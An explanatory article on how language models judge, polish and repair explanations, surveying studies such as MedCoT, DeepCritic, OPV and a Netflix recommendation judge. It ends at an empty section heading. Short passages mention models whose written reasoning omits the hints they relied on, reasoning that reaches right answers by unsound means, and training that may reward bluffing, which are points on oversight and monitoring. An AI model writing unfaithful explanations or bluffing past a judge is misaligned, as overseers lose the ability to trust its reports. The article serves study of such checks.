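# Checking and rewriting model-written explanations: judging correctness, then polishing or repairing

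## What does it mean to critique and revise an explanation?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. When asked a question, it usually gives an answer and reasons for it. The reasons can be wrong even when the answer is right, so researchers have built procedures in which a model reads an explanation, judges it and rewrites it. One procedure has two steps. First, the model that wrote the explanation, or a different one, decides whether it is correct. If it is correct, it is left alone or worded more fully. If it is wrong, a model rewrites it, often with information that the first attempt lacked.

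Suppose a model is asked whether a metal spoon or a wooden spoon will feel colder after a night in the same drawer. It answers that the metal spoon will, and explains, "Metal loses more heat overnight than wood, so by morning the metal spoon is at a lower temperature." The answer is right, but the explanation is false. By morning both spoons are at the temperature of the drawer. The metal one feels colder because it conducts heat better than wood, so it draws heat out of a warm hand faster.

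### The parts of the procedure

The model's sentence about overnight cooling is an *explanation*, or rationale, which is text that gives reasons for an answer. An explanation can come before or after the answer. Step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before answering is called a *chain of thought*.

A *critique* is a written assessment of what is right and wrong in an explanation. In the spoon example, a good critique would be that two objects in the same drawer end up at the same temperature, so the metal spoon cannot be colder. A model's critique of its own explanation is called a *self-critique*.

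Gu, Tafjord and Clark (2023), in *Digital Socrates*, turned critiquing into a task with a fixed format. Their critique has five parts: a statement of the most serious flaw, a category for that flaw, a general suggestion about the misconception behind it, a specific suggestion for the question at hand, and a score from 0 to 5. The categories cover most of what can go wrong:

- misunderstanding the question or the answer options
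- giving the answer with no real justification
- incorrect information
- missing information
- an incorrect leap in the reasoning
- reasoning that stops short of the answer
- an answer that does not match the explanation's own conclusion
- irrelevant material

In one example, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, had to choose the term that best describes the heat and noise a lawnmower produces. It chose "mechanical advantage" instead of the answer key's "an increase in entropy", and wrote that the heat and noise result from turning the fuel's energy into mechanical energy. The critique model labeled that sentence as incorrect information, named vibration, friction and combustion as the real sources, and gave the explanation 2 out of 5.

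To decide what to do after a score of 2, the procedure still needs a *verdict*, a decision on whether the explanation is correct. A model that gives verdicts is a *judge*, even if it also wrote the explanation. The checking prompt in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) requires the judge to end with one of two fixed sentences, one for a correct solution and one for an incorrect one. Ordinary code can then find the sentence and pick the next prompt.

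The wording of the judge's prompt can change the verdict. The critique prompt in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) requires a T or an F depending on whether "the answer is correct". A judge that takes this literally will pass the spoon answer, even though its physics is false. The evaluator prompt in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) allows a yes only if both the answer and its reasoning are correct, so the spoon answer should fail.

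To *polish* an explanation is to expand or reword it without changing its conclusion, after the judge has accepted it. If the judge has rejected the explanation, to *repair* it is to rewrite it so that its reasoning becomes correct. A repair often uses *extra context*, which is information the model didn't have when it wrote the first explanation. For the spoons, this could be a thermometer reading of 20 °C for each one or a textbook page on heat conduction. For a question about a picture, it could be a caption.

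### Four properties that come apart

Calling an explanation "correct" runs several things together, and the spoons are enough to separate them.

The first is a correct final answer, which the model gave (the metal spoon). The second is valid reasoning, meaning the explanation contains no false claims and its steps support its conclusion. The sentence about overnight cooling does not meet this second standard.

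An explanation can also be true but incomplete. Suppose the model had written only "metal conducts heat better than wood". That is true and is the main point, but it leaves out that both spoons are at the same temperature and that the hand is warmer than either. A reader of this short explanation couldn't predict that in a sauna, where the spoons are hotter than the hand, the same mechanism would make the metal one feel hotter than the wooden one.

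*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. If the model answered "metal" only because the words "cold" and "metal" often appear together in its training text, and then wrote a flawless paragraph about conduction, that paragraph would be valid and complete but unfaithful. According to *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), even an objectively correct explanation is unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion in a different way. The false sentence about overnight cooling could also be faithful, if that mistake led the model to its answer.

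Nobody can tell from the text which of these happened. The possibility is worth taking seriously. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites earlier work in which models trained to reason at length, when they relied on a hint, mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

The literature uses "faithful" inconsistently. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) calls reasoning "unfaithful" when the conclusion does not follow from the written steps, which is a failure of validity in the terms above. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a third usage, in which faithfulness means how well the output matches what the user supplied.

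### How often right answers rest on wrong reasons

Cases like the spoon one are not rare. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 step-by-step solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 hard physics questions. Of these, 130 had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but a false step. So about 16% of the right answers (24 of 154) came with faulty reasoning.

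That figure is less reliable than it looks. Physicists annotated 174 of the solutions, two language models debated all of them, and the two sets of labels agreed only 79% of the time on whether an error was present. The lead author decided the label in 16 of the 24 critical cases.

Other counts range from similar to far higher, and much of the variation seems to come from what each group counted and which models it tested. Yeadon and colleagues counted only false claims as errors, not missing proofs or plausible claims without support. Gu and colleagues did count missing information, and found flaws in 13% of correctly answered cases, but their questions covered grade-school science and common sense, and their models date from 2023.

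*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) reports that 50% to 69% of correct answers from three small models had flawed reasoning. The models had seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Three other language models scored each step as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a solution counted as flawed if its average fell below 0.8, so one wrong step out of four was enough. The high rate therefore reflects old, small models and a strict cut-off at least as much as any general tendency. In Advani's example, a model asked for 15% of 80 multiplies 80 by 0.2 and writes down 12. The factor should be 0.15, and 80 times 0.2 is 16, so the two mistakes cancel and the answer is correct.

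Cancelling errors are only one way for this to happen. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, looked at solutions in which a small mathematics model reached the right answer by unsound reasoning, and sorted them into six types. In one type, a bad method gives the right answer by coincidence, as when the model reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. In another, the error doesn't affect the answer, as when the model finds x = −5 instead of 5 but only needs the absolute value. A model may also check a rule on three cases and declare it universal, or assume without proof that a triangle is equilateral when that happens to be the relevant case. The most common type was neglecting the conditions under which an operation is allowed, such as dividing by x without checking that x is not zero.

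In the sixth type, the "miracle step" that gave the paper its title, the derivation wanders and then the correct expression appears without justification. To find out where it came from, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without writing any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The right one was among them for 83% of the miracle-step problems, compared with 63% for the other types. They think memorisation during training probably contributed. If so, these solutions are unfaithful as well as invalid, because the model could reach the answer without the steps it wrote.

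The same faults appeared in stronger models, in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. Mang and colleagues had picked questions that their small model only ever got right by bad reasoning, so these figures don't show how often the faults occur in general.

In several of the six types, a justification is missing but no claim is false. Yeadon and colleagues would accept some of those explanations. A judge needs to know which standard applies, or "correct" will mean different things for different explanations.

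### From Self-Refine to a verdict

Models were revising their own output before the split between polishing and repairing became explicit. The best-known early scheme is Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues published in 2023. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) places it among the methods that improve output by spending more computation when the model is in use. The loop is simple:

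1. The model receives a question x and writes a first output, y⁽⁰⁾.
2. The model receives the question and its latest output and writes feedback on it.
3. The model receives the feedback as well and writes a new output, y⁽¹⁾.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until a preset number of rounds is up, or until the output stops improving much.

One model does all of this, with no further training.

If the spoon explanation goes through this loop, the feedback may identify the error about temperature, and the next draft will be better. But the feedback could equally be praise for the clear wording and a request for an example, and then the next draft will repeat the false claim and add a remark about cold door handles. Feedback in this loop can include a judgement of correctness but doesn't have to, since "improve this" can mean either fixing the explanation or embellishing it.

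The two-step procedure first judges whether an explanation is correct, and that verdict determines the instructions for the second step and possibly the information provided. *Double-Checker* (2025) builds its training examples in a similar way. A critique follows the first answer, and new reasoning and a new solution are added only if that answer was wrong. MedCoT (2024), a system for questions about medical images, comes close to the full procedure but leaves accepted explanations unchanged.

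A wrong verdict now does more damage. If the judge accepts the overnight-cooling story, the polishing step will make it longer and smoother. If the judge rejects a sound explanation, the repair prompt assumes there is a mistake, and the model may invent one.

### Where the feedback comes from

Pan and colleagues describe three roles in the wider family of methods, by analogy with medicine. A language model (the patient) produces an output, a critic model (the doctor) examines it and gives feedback, and a refine model (the treatment) uses the feedback to produce a new output. In their notation, the critic is a function C: X × Y → F, from an input and an output to feedback, and the refine model is R: X × Y × F → Y. The simplest feedback is a verdict, a single bit that means good or bad. A critique is feedback in ordinary language, which carries more information. The two-step procedure uses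 the verdict to choose between polishing and repairing, and the critique to guide the rewrite.

Pan and colleagues' survey divides automated feedback by source. *Self-feedback* comes from the model that wrote the output. *External feedback* comes from another trained model, a tool such as a code interpreter, a knowledge source such as Wikipedia, or an evaluation metric. They also sort methods by whether correction happens during training, while the output is being generated, or after it is finished, which they call post-hoc correction. Checking and rewriting a finished explanation is post-hoc correction, unless the results go back into training.

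Their taxonomy covers the source of the feedback, but the source of the material for the repair is a separate choice. A model can judge the spoon explanation from memory alone and then rewrite it using a physics textbook. If the new version is better, the improvement may come from the textbook rather than the self-critique, and an experiment that changes both at once can't separate their effects.

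### Three uses

People run the procedure for three purposes, and these put different demands on an explanation.

The first purpose is to get the final answer right more often, and the explanation matters only as a means to that. By this measure, fixing the spoon explanation achieves nothing, because the answer, "metal", was already right.

The second is training data. STaR and Constitutional AI, both from 2022, are early examples of training a model on text that it has generated or revised itself. In *Critique-GRPO* (2025), another training method, a model answers again after receiving a step-by-step critique that ends in "correct" or "incorrect". Developers who build training data often have the *gold answer*, the known correct answer, which nobody has when the model is in use. They can use it to filter explanations, but checking only the answer would let the overnight-cooling story into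 the data, and the next model would learn from it.

The third purpose is to give people explanations that they can check. A pupil who wants to understand heat needs valid and complete reasoning, but doesn't need to know how the model arrived at it. Gu and colleagues address this need, and explicitly make no claim about how models reason internally. Someone who oversees an AI system needs more. Yeadon and colleagues study faulty physics solutions partly because a right answer with bad reasoning resembles a system that produces acceptable output by unacceptable means. A monitor that checks only conclusions will pass both.

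For that reader, faithfulness also matters, and a convincing explanation can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a court that sees a model's prediction of whether someone will reoffend, along with an explanation. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome if the judge takes it for the model's real reasoning.

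## How does the two-step procedure run?

The whole procedure fits into a short program:

```
inputs: question q, answer a, explanation e, repair limit K

repairs = 0
repeat:
    critique, verdict = JUDGE(q, a, e)
    if verdict is CORRECT:
        return a, POLISH(q, a, e)
    if repairs = K:
        return nothing
    context = LOOK_UP(q, critique)
    a, e = REPAIR(q, a, e, critique, context)
    repairs = repairs + 1
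```

JUDGE, POLISH and REPAIR are each a call to a language model with its own prompt, and the same model can be used for all three. LOOK_UP fetches the extra context, for example from a search engine, a calculator or an image-captioning model. REPAIR returns an answer as well as an explanation, because better reasoning can lead to a different answer. The program stops when JUDGE accepts a draft or after K repairs. If K is 3, JUDGE runs on at most four drafts.

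### The spoons in both branches

Take the earlier question about the two spoons in the drawer. A simple prompt for the judge would be:

> Below are a question, an answer and an explanation. Point out anything in the explanation that is false or does not follow. Then write CORRECT if the answer and every claim in the explanation are right. Otherwise write INCORRECT.

Suppose the answer is "the metal spoon" and the explanation is "Metal conducts heat better than wood." The judge finds no false claim and writes CORRECT, so the program sends the polishing prompt:

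> This explanation is correct. Add the steps that a twelve-year-old would need. Keep the answer and the main reason.

The model might produce, "Both spoons are as warm as the drawer, and your hand is warmer than that. Heat flows out of your hand into the spoon you pick up. Metal conducts heat better than wood, so it takes the heat faster and feels colder." A pupil would learn more from this version, but it contains claims the judge hasn't checked, such as that the two spoons are the same temperature. These claims are true, but the program would have returned them even if they were false. A careful developer would send polished text back to the judge.

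Now suppose the explanation is the false one, that the metal spoon cools more overnight. The judge points out the mistake and ends with INCORRECT. The program looks up a thermometer reading and sends the repair prompt, along with the critique:

> This explanation is wrong, for the reason given in the critique. Write a new one that fits this measurement: both spoons were at 20 °C in the morning.

The model might reply, "Both spoons are at 20 °C, so neither has cooled more than the other. Your hand is warmer than that, and metal draws heat from it faster than wood does, so the metal spoon feels colder." The measurement rules out the old explanation, but the model had to supply the part about conduction from memory. It could have got that part wrong, so the program goes back to JUDGE after every repair.

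Both branches end in almost the same paragraph, so a reader who sees only the final text can't tell that one version started from a false claim.

### MedCoT, a system for medical images

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MedCoT*, tested a procedure close to this one on questions about X-rays and other scans. Their system works in three stages:

1. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, receives the image and the question and writes a rationale step by step.
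2. The same model receives a prompt that asks whether the rationale is valid for this question and image. If Gemini judges it "effective", the rationale stays. If Gemini judges it "ineffective", it writes a new one. In this stage Gemini also writes a caption for the image.
3. A much smaller model, with about 256 million parameters, reads the image, the question, the caption and the surviving rationale, and gives the final answer. Liu and colleagues trained this model on questions with known answers.

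They call the three roles the Initial Specialist, the Follow-up Specialist and the Diagnostic Specialist. Their equation for the second stage has two cases:

```
R_f = R_i                      if R_i is effective
R_f = LLM(T, I, prompt_f)      if R_i is ineffective
```

Here R_i is the initial rationale, R_f is the rationale after review, T is the text of the question with any answer options, and I is the image. The review therefore returns an accepted rationale word for word, without polishing it. The repair also uses no extra context, since Gemini had T and I the first time. The caption goes to the small answering model and does not appear among the repair's inputs.

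In one published example, the initial rationale for a brain scan described fluid that was not there. The review removed that description, and the small model then answered correctly.

To measure what the review contributes, Liu and colleagues ran an ablation, removing parts of the system and measuring accuracy again. They did the same for the answering model's "mixture of experts", a set of small sub-networks from which the model selects two for each question. VQA-RAD and SLAKE-EN are two standard sets of questions about medical images.

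| Review by Gemini | Mixture of experts | VQA-RAD (% correct) | SLAKE-EN (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 77.57 | 83.17 |
| yes | no | 82.72 | 86.05 |
| no | yes | 80.88 | 83.65 |
| yes | yes | 87.50 | 87.26 |

With the mixture of experts in place, the review raised accuracy from 80.88% to 87.50% on VQA-RAD and from 83.65% to 87.26% on SLAKE-EN. It also helped without the mixture and with every number of experts Liu and colleagues tried. The gains are modest in absolute terms. The VQA-RAD percentages are consistent with a test set of 272 questions, so the gain there would be 18 more correct answers, and the table has no error bars.

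The full system beat Gemini's own answers by much more, 27.21 points on VQA-RAD and 14.66 on SLAKE-EN. Most of that lead comes from the trained answering model, since the system was still about 17 points ahead on VQA-RAD without the review or the mixture of experts.

The review's gain also may not come only from better rationales, because the Follow-up Specialist writes the captions as well as the verdicts. Liu and colleagues describe the comparison as one "involving only the initial and diagnostic specialists". If this is literally true, the answering model lost the captions as well as the reviewed rationales. One of their plots labels the conditions only by whose rationales the model used, which may mean that the captions stayed, but the main text doesn't settle this. A clean test would give the answering model the same captions in both runs and change only the rationales.

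The ablation also measures only the answers. Liu and colleagues do not report in the main text how many rationales Gemini rejected or how often its verdicts were right. The gain could therefore come from many small repairs or a few important ones, and some rewritten rationales could still be false.

Liu and colleagues show a case where the review failed. The question was whether a scan showed pneumomediastinum, which is air in the space between the lungs. Gemini first wrote a rationale saying it did, then accepted that rationale on review, and the final answer was wrong. The researchers attribute the error to the language model's limits and acknowledge that their design reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them. As the equation shows, a false rationale that Gemini accepts goes straight to the answering model. Gemini also reviews the rationale with the same image and abilities it used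 to write it.

### What the judge reads and what it passes on

A judge can read only the finished explanation, or also the rough work that came before it. Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia separates the two. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts, a Generator, a Verifier and a Reviser, each making its own calls to a Gemini model. The researchers had noticed that the model could recognise flaws it had missed while writing a solution if they separated the final output from its intermediate thinking and added suitable prompts.

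They offer two possible reasons but did not test which is right. Training may reward a model for guessing or bluffing, or a long train of thought may mislead the model by making a wrong solution look more probable than it would on its own.

Aletheia scored higher than Deep Think, Google's strongest reasoning system at the time, on two sets of mathematics problems. Both systems used the same base model, and Aletheia scored higher at every amount of computation tested for Deep Think. But this compares two whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the rough work from the Verifier.

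The judge's feedback to the repair step also matters. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix system that writes one-sentence explanations for recommendations, linking each title to something the member has already watched, by genre or tone for instance. If the judge rejects a draft, its stated reason becomes the instruction for the next one. A wrong reason therefore misdirects the rewrite, even if the judge was right to reject the draft.

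Kong and colleagues tried to prevent this when they tuned the judge. They started with about 900 explanations that people had marked as pass or fail, with a written reason for every fail. The judge marked the same explanations, and another model rewrote its scoring instructions based on its mistakes, which included rejecting an explanation for the wrong reason. To check the reasons, a separate model compared the judge's with the human ones. This model's comparisons matched those of human raters on 98.6% of 300 pairs.

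Kong and colleagues compared this method with a version that learned only from wrong verdicts. On two of three criteria, the judge that also learned from wrong reasons caught more bad explanations, though on one of those two criteria it also rejected more good ones. On the third, the original instructions already worked well and neither method made a clear difference. These results measure how well the judge agreed with people, and the paper does not report whether the better reasons led to better second drafts.

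### Keeping, polishing and partial rewriting

MedCoT and the Netflix system both keep an accepted explanation unchanged, which saves a model call and cannot introduce an error. Polishing would also add little, because MedCoT passes the explanation to another model and a Netflix member wants only one sentence. Polishing is more useful for pupils and others who need steps that a correct but short explanation leaves out.

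A developer can rewrite a rejected explanation in full or from the first wrong step. A single sentence about a film has no separate steps, so it is rewritten in full. But if a ten-step solution first goes wrong at the seventh step, a full rewrite could introduce errors into the six correct ones. Critic-CoT, a 2024 method for training models to critique step by step, keeps the steps before the first error and continues from there.

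A partial rewrite works only if the judge correctly locates the mistake. If the mistake is in step 3 but the judge flags only its consequence in step 7, a partial rewrite will keep the mistake and build on it, whereas a full rewrite might avoid it.

Some mathematics agents divide the work more finely. According to *Turing Agent* (2026), a system called Danus has several workers add claims to a shared graph of facts, and a separate language model reviews each claim, so the system can reject one claim and keep others that don't depend on it. *Turing Agent* distinguishes this kind of review from formal proof checking, in which a program verifies each step by fixed logical rules.

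### How many rounds

MedCoT reviews each rationale once and does not judge the repaired version. The Netflix system goes round several times:

1. A language model drafts an explanation for a title.
2. The judge marks it pass or fail on each of the required criteria and gives a reason.
3. If the draft passes every criterion, it can go to members.
4. If it fails any of them, the program adds the judge's reason to the prompt and the model drafts again, up to three times.
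5. If the last draft still fails, the program drops it, and members see no explanation for that title.

The team chose a limit of three retries after testing four writer models on 1,000 explanations. The three stronger models had made at least 80% of their possible gains after three or four retries. The weakest model's pass rate was still below 50% after twelve. Kong and colleagues conclude that revision improves a capable model's explanations but cannot make up for a weak model. In live use with the strongest model, more than 75% of explanations passed within the limit, and the whole pipeline cost a few thousand dollars a week.

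These pass rates are cumulative. An explanation that has passed stays in the count, so the rate cannot fall as retries increase. Kong and colleagues attribute the rise to the judge's reasons, which guide the next draft. That is plausible, but writing a new draft without feedback would also raise the rate. Separating the two effects would require comparing retries that include the judge's reasons with retries that don't.

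The judge also decides what counts as a pass, so some of the gain could come from bad drafts that it wrongly accepted. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts one bad draft in ten, and for some title the model writes only bad drafts. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of four drafts passes is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. In practice, errors on similar drafts are unlikely to be independent, and the real figure could be lower, but every extra round still gives a bad explanation another chance to pass.

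Kong and colleagues guarded against this in two ways. When they tuned the judge, they gave three times as much weight to catching bad explanations as to passing good ones. Each week, people also rated about 300 explanations, including some that had passed only after revision. The judge had to score no worse than two standard deviations below the average human rater, and it did so every week of the trial. This test is fairly lenient, since a judge can pass it and still be worse than most of the raters. In the weekly reviews, people also found explanations that met every required criterion but still seemed confusing or oddly framed.

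The system then went through a five-week trial with tens of millions of members. Compared with members who saw no explanations, those who saw them shifted their viewing towards titles they had not watched before by a relative 0.2%, and had 0.3% more sessions in which they found something to play. Both differences were statistically significant. The trial had no group that saw unchecked first drafts, so the effect of the judging and rewriting is unknown.

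### Choosing between the old version and the new one

In the pseudocode, a repair replaces the previous draft. If the judge wrongly rejected "metal conducts heat better than wood" and the repair produced an explanation based on metal being naturally cold, the program would discard the better text.

Two methods from 2023, both by Shridhar and colleagues, add a step that can undo such a mistake. SCREWS, a framework with three modules, samples a first answer, revises it if a check calls for it, and then selects between the original and the revision. It can select using a language model or a simple rule such as a majority vote.

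In ART, short for "Ask, Refine, and Trust", a model called the Asker first generates smaller questions about the problem to determine whether the initial answer needs work. For the spoons, one question might be whether the two are at the same temperature in the morning. ART would then rewrite an explanation that conflicts with the answer to that question. After a rewrite, a model called the Truster ranks the original and the revision, and ART outputs the higher-ranked one.

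A selection step helps only insofar as its mistakes differ from the judge's. If a model rejects the good explanation because of an error about metal, the same model will probably choose the bad one when it compares the two. ART partly avoids this problem by using a separately trained, smaller model for its decisions. The program can also select without further judging, for example by keeping the original unless several independent repairs agree on a different answer.

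### Returning nothing

Netflix loses little by dropping an explanation, whereas a misleading one would damage trust. MedCoT, by contrast, always gives an answer. Someone who asks about a scan may prefer that to no answer, although a doctor would also find it useful to know that the system could not find an explanation that passed review.

A program can benefit from leaving some problems unanswered, as Aletheia does. Its three parts keep working until the Verifier approves a solution or they reach a preset limit on attempts, and in many cases it returns no solution. On 30 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, it returned solutions to 29, and human graders put its accuracy on those at 96%. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60%, with just over 82% accuracy on those.

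Feng and colleagues consider this habit a strength. Mathematicians have little time to check machine-written proofs, and they suspect that many would accept fewer solutions in exchange for more reliable ones. Even so, nearly a fifth of the solutions the Verifier accepted at PhD level were wrong. The figures also don't show how many, if any, of the solutions Aletheia withheld were right. To count those, someone would have to grade the rejected drafts as well.

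## How well can a model tell whether an explanation is correct?

A judge can err by accepting a bad explanation or rejecting a good one. Its *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong answers or explanations that it calls correct. This rate means little without the share of good explanations that the judge rejects, because a judge that rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero but is useless.

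### Verdicts on the answer, the explanation and each step

The final answer is the easiest part to check. Developers who have the correct answer can compare the two with ordinary code, but the code will pass every bad explanation that ends in the right answer. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, estimated how common such explanations are. They took 674,000 solutions to mathematics problems from a popular training set whose makers had checked only the final answers. Their own judge model, OPV, checked each solution eight times and flagged it if at least six checks found an error. It flagged 53,700. Experts then read 50 of the flagged solutions and confirmed errors in 44. This suggests that about 7% of the whole set has faulty reasoning, and the true share is probably higher, because nobody counted the flawed solutions that OPV passed.

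A verdict on the whole explanation can catch such cases, but the label "incorrect" alone doesn't show which part needs repair. It also doesn't distinguish a good explanation with one mistake from complete nonsense.

A judge that checks each step reads the steps in order and returns the number of the first wrong one, or −1 if it finds none. Wu and colleagues stop at the first error because everything after it rests on a false premise, even if the later steps are valid in themselves. A repair can then start at that step. But a judge that only looks for false steps can miss an omission. A proof that never deals with the case x = 0, for example, is incomplete even if every line in it is true.

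False alarms also add up over a long explanation. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects each correct step with 2% probability, independently of the others. It will then accept a flawless twenty-step solution only 0.98²⁰ of the time, or about 67%.

### Noticing an error, naming it and fixing it

Gu and colleagues' flaw categories, described earlier, are useful only if a model can apply them as people would. To test whether models can, the researchers had three critics assess explanations for 270 questions on science and common sense. The critics were GPT-4 and two much smaller models, named Digital Socrates, that the researchers had trained for the task. Crowdworkers rated the critiques and also assessed the explanations.

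| Critic | Critiques rated good | Flaw category overlaps with people's | Score within one point of people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92% | 81% | 88% |
| Digital Socrates, 13 billion parameters | 82% | 84% | 87% |
| Digital Socrates, 7 billion parameters | 75% | 84% | 88% |

The small models came close to GPT-4 at sorting flaws, though people liked their critiques less. The last column is a loose test of agreement because the scale has only six points, and a critic that gives 4 (a minor flaw) to an explanation people consider perfect still counts as agreeing with them.

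The critics also had the answer key, which a judge in ordinary use would not have. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, a model had to pick a short-term store of carbon from four options. It chose limestone, explaining that limestone is "a short-term storage for carbon". The critic correctly replied that limestone stores carbon for a long time. But the critic had been given the right answer, "carbohydrates stored in fruits and vegetables", so it did not have to work out whether limestone was wrong.

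A judge may also detect a flaw without being able to describe it. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained models to critique summaries, then compared how well the models could tell good outputs from bad ones with how well their critiques pointed out what was wrong. Even the large models seemed to detect flaws that their critiques left out. Such a judge could sort explanations well enough for polishing or repair, but give the repair step little information about what to fix.

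In 2023, Tyen and colleagues gave models pieces of reasoning that contained a mistake and asked where it was. The models did poorly, even when the mistake was clear-cut. But when the researchers told them where the mistake was, the models could often correct it, and their accuracy rose on all five reasoning tasks. For models of that period, finding the error was the harder part of self-correction.

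### How DeepCritic checks a step

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCritic*, blame missed errors on shallow critiques, in which the judge repeats a step's reasoning and then agrees with it. Their example is a problem about four consecutive positive even integers whose sum is a perfect square. The solution calls the integers x, x + 2, x + 4 and x + 6 and sets their sum, 4x + 12, equal to y². In step 2 it rewrites this as 4x = (y − 2)(y + 2) − 8 and concludes that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4.

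Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, repeats the step and calls it correct. After Yang and colleagues' training, the same model works through the algebra itself:

1. Since 4x + 12 is divisible by 4, so is y², and y must be even.
2. Writing y as 2k gives 4x + 12 = 4k², so x = k² − 3.
3. This x is a whole number for any whole k, so y only has to be even. The claim about divisibility by 4 is too strong.
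4. Step 2 is wrong, so the verdict is 2.

Yang and colleagues present this as a success, but the critique mistakenly leaves out the requirement that x be even. If k² − 3 is even, then k is odd and y is twice an odd number, so y − 2 and y + 2 are both divisible by 4, as stated in the solution. In the smallest case, 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 36, y is 6, and y − 2 and y + 2 are 4 and 8. A repair that followed this critique would replace a true statement with a weaker one. A fair objection would have been that the solution gave no proper reason for the claim.

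The usual tests would give this critique full marks, because they compare only the step number with a human label. Yang and colleagues used three such sets of labelled solutions. MR-GSM8K contains school arithmetic, PRM800K contains competition problems, and ProcessBench has four parts that range from school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. The score is

```
F1 = 2ab / (a + b)
```

where a is the percentage of flawed solutions in which the judge names the first wrong step, and b is the percentage of flawless solutions that it accepts. A judge that accepts everything gets 100 for b, but 0 for a and so 0 overall.

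| Judge | School arithmetic (ProcessBench) | Hardest olympiad part (ProcessBench) | Average of all six parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42.9 | 25.9 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 72.2 | 43.1 | 54.6 |
| GPT-4o | 72.1 | 53.4 | 58.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 71.9 | 46.8 | 63.4 |
| DeepCritic, after fine-tuning | 59.2 | 43.0 | 54.1 |
| DeepCritic, after reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 57.2 | 67.1 |

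The training had two stages. In the first, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct critiqued one step at a time, then wrote a second critique that either tried a different method or looked for faults in the first. It merged the two, and about 4,500 of the resulting critiques became training examples for the 7-billion-parameter model. In the examples that Yang and colleagues kept, the first critique had accepted 565 of 4,100 wrong steps, which the second critique caught. They kept only solutions where the second critique matched the human labels throughout, so the first critiques were probably worse on the full set.

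In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model received a reward whenever its final verdict was right. The reward didn't depend on its reasons, so a critique like the one about even integers would receive the same reward as a sound one.

Yang and colleagues also trained a version without human labels in the second stage. They cut a solution off after each step and had a model finish it several times. They took the first wrong step to be the one where every attempt failed from that step and all later ones, while most attempts from each earlier step succeeded. This version averaged 63.5. Its labels are based on whether the model can still reach the right answer, so a false statement that doesn't affect the answer would not be marked as wrong.

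DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained to reason at length before answering but not specifically to critique, scored nearly as well as DeepCritic. With a majority vote over eight verdicts, it averaged 69.9 and DeepCritic averaged 70.5. Much of the ability to judge mathematics therefore seems to come with general reasoning ability.

### Judging long reasoning from a summary

Models that reason at length try ideas, abandon them and recalculate. A judge that reads this reasoning from the top may stop at a mistake that the model later corrected. To avoid this, Wu and colleagues first have another model summarise the reasoning, keeping only the steps that lead to the answer. Their verifier, OPV, then looks for the first wrong step in the summary.

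To train OPV, Wu and colleagues had it judge each solution several times and sent experts mainly the cases where its verdicts disagreed. The experts marked the first error and explained it. After several rounds, the team had more than 40,000 labelled solutions, from school to undergraduate level, and set aside 2,200 as a test called OPV-Bench. During reinforcement learning, OPV lost a point if it misjudged whether a solution had an error. If it correctly reported an error but named the wrong step, it still earned a reward, which was smaller the further that step was from the actual first error.

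The table gives the accuracy of OPV and four other models, each by majority vote over eight verdicts and without the correct answer.

| Judge | ProcessBench: is there an error? | OPV-Bench: is there an error? | OPV-Bench: exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPV | 95.8% | 83.1% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 95.2% | 75.2% | 61.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 96.2% | 75.6% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 96.0% | 71.7% | 56.9% |
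| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (OPV before training) | 93.3% | 69.4% | 61.7% |

All five did well on ProcessBench but much worse on OPV-Bench. Wu and colleagues explain that the ProcessBench solutions come from models that did not reason at length and made more elementary mistakes, while newer models make subtler ones. On OPV-Bench, most of the other open models recognised sound solutions but accepted too many flawed ones.

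OPV's lead is less certain than it looks, because OPV was trained on the same kind of expert labels that make up OPV-Bench and had no advantage on ProcessBench. The OPV paper also calculates F1 with a different formula from the one Yang and colleagues use, so its scores can't show whether OPV or DeepCritic is better.

Wu and colleagues repeated the test with the correct answer in the prompt. This raised the five models' accuracy at detecting errors on OPV-Bench by 2 to 9 percentage points, but only OPV got above 80%, so a developer who has the correct answers still needs a good judge of the reasoning.

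The summary can misrepresent the original reasoning. Experts read 50 flagged solutions and found no error in six, and in two of those six the summary had introduced a gap. A summariser could also hide a real mistake. The judge would then approve a cleaner argument than the one the first model wrote, so the program should pass on the checked summary, not the original.

### When the judge sees the writer's reasoning

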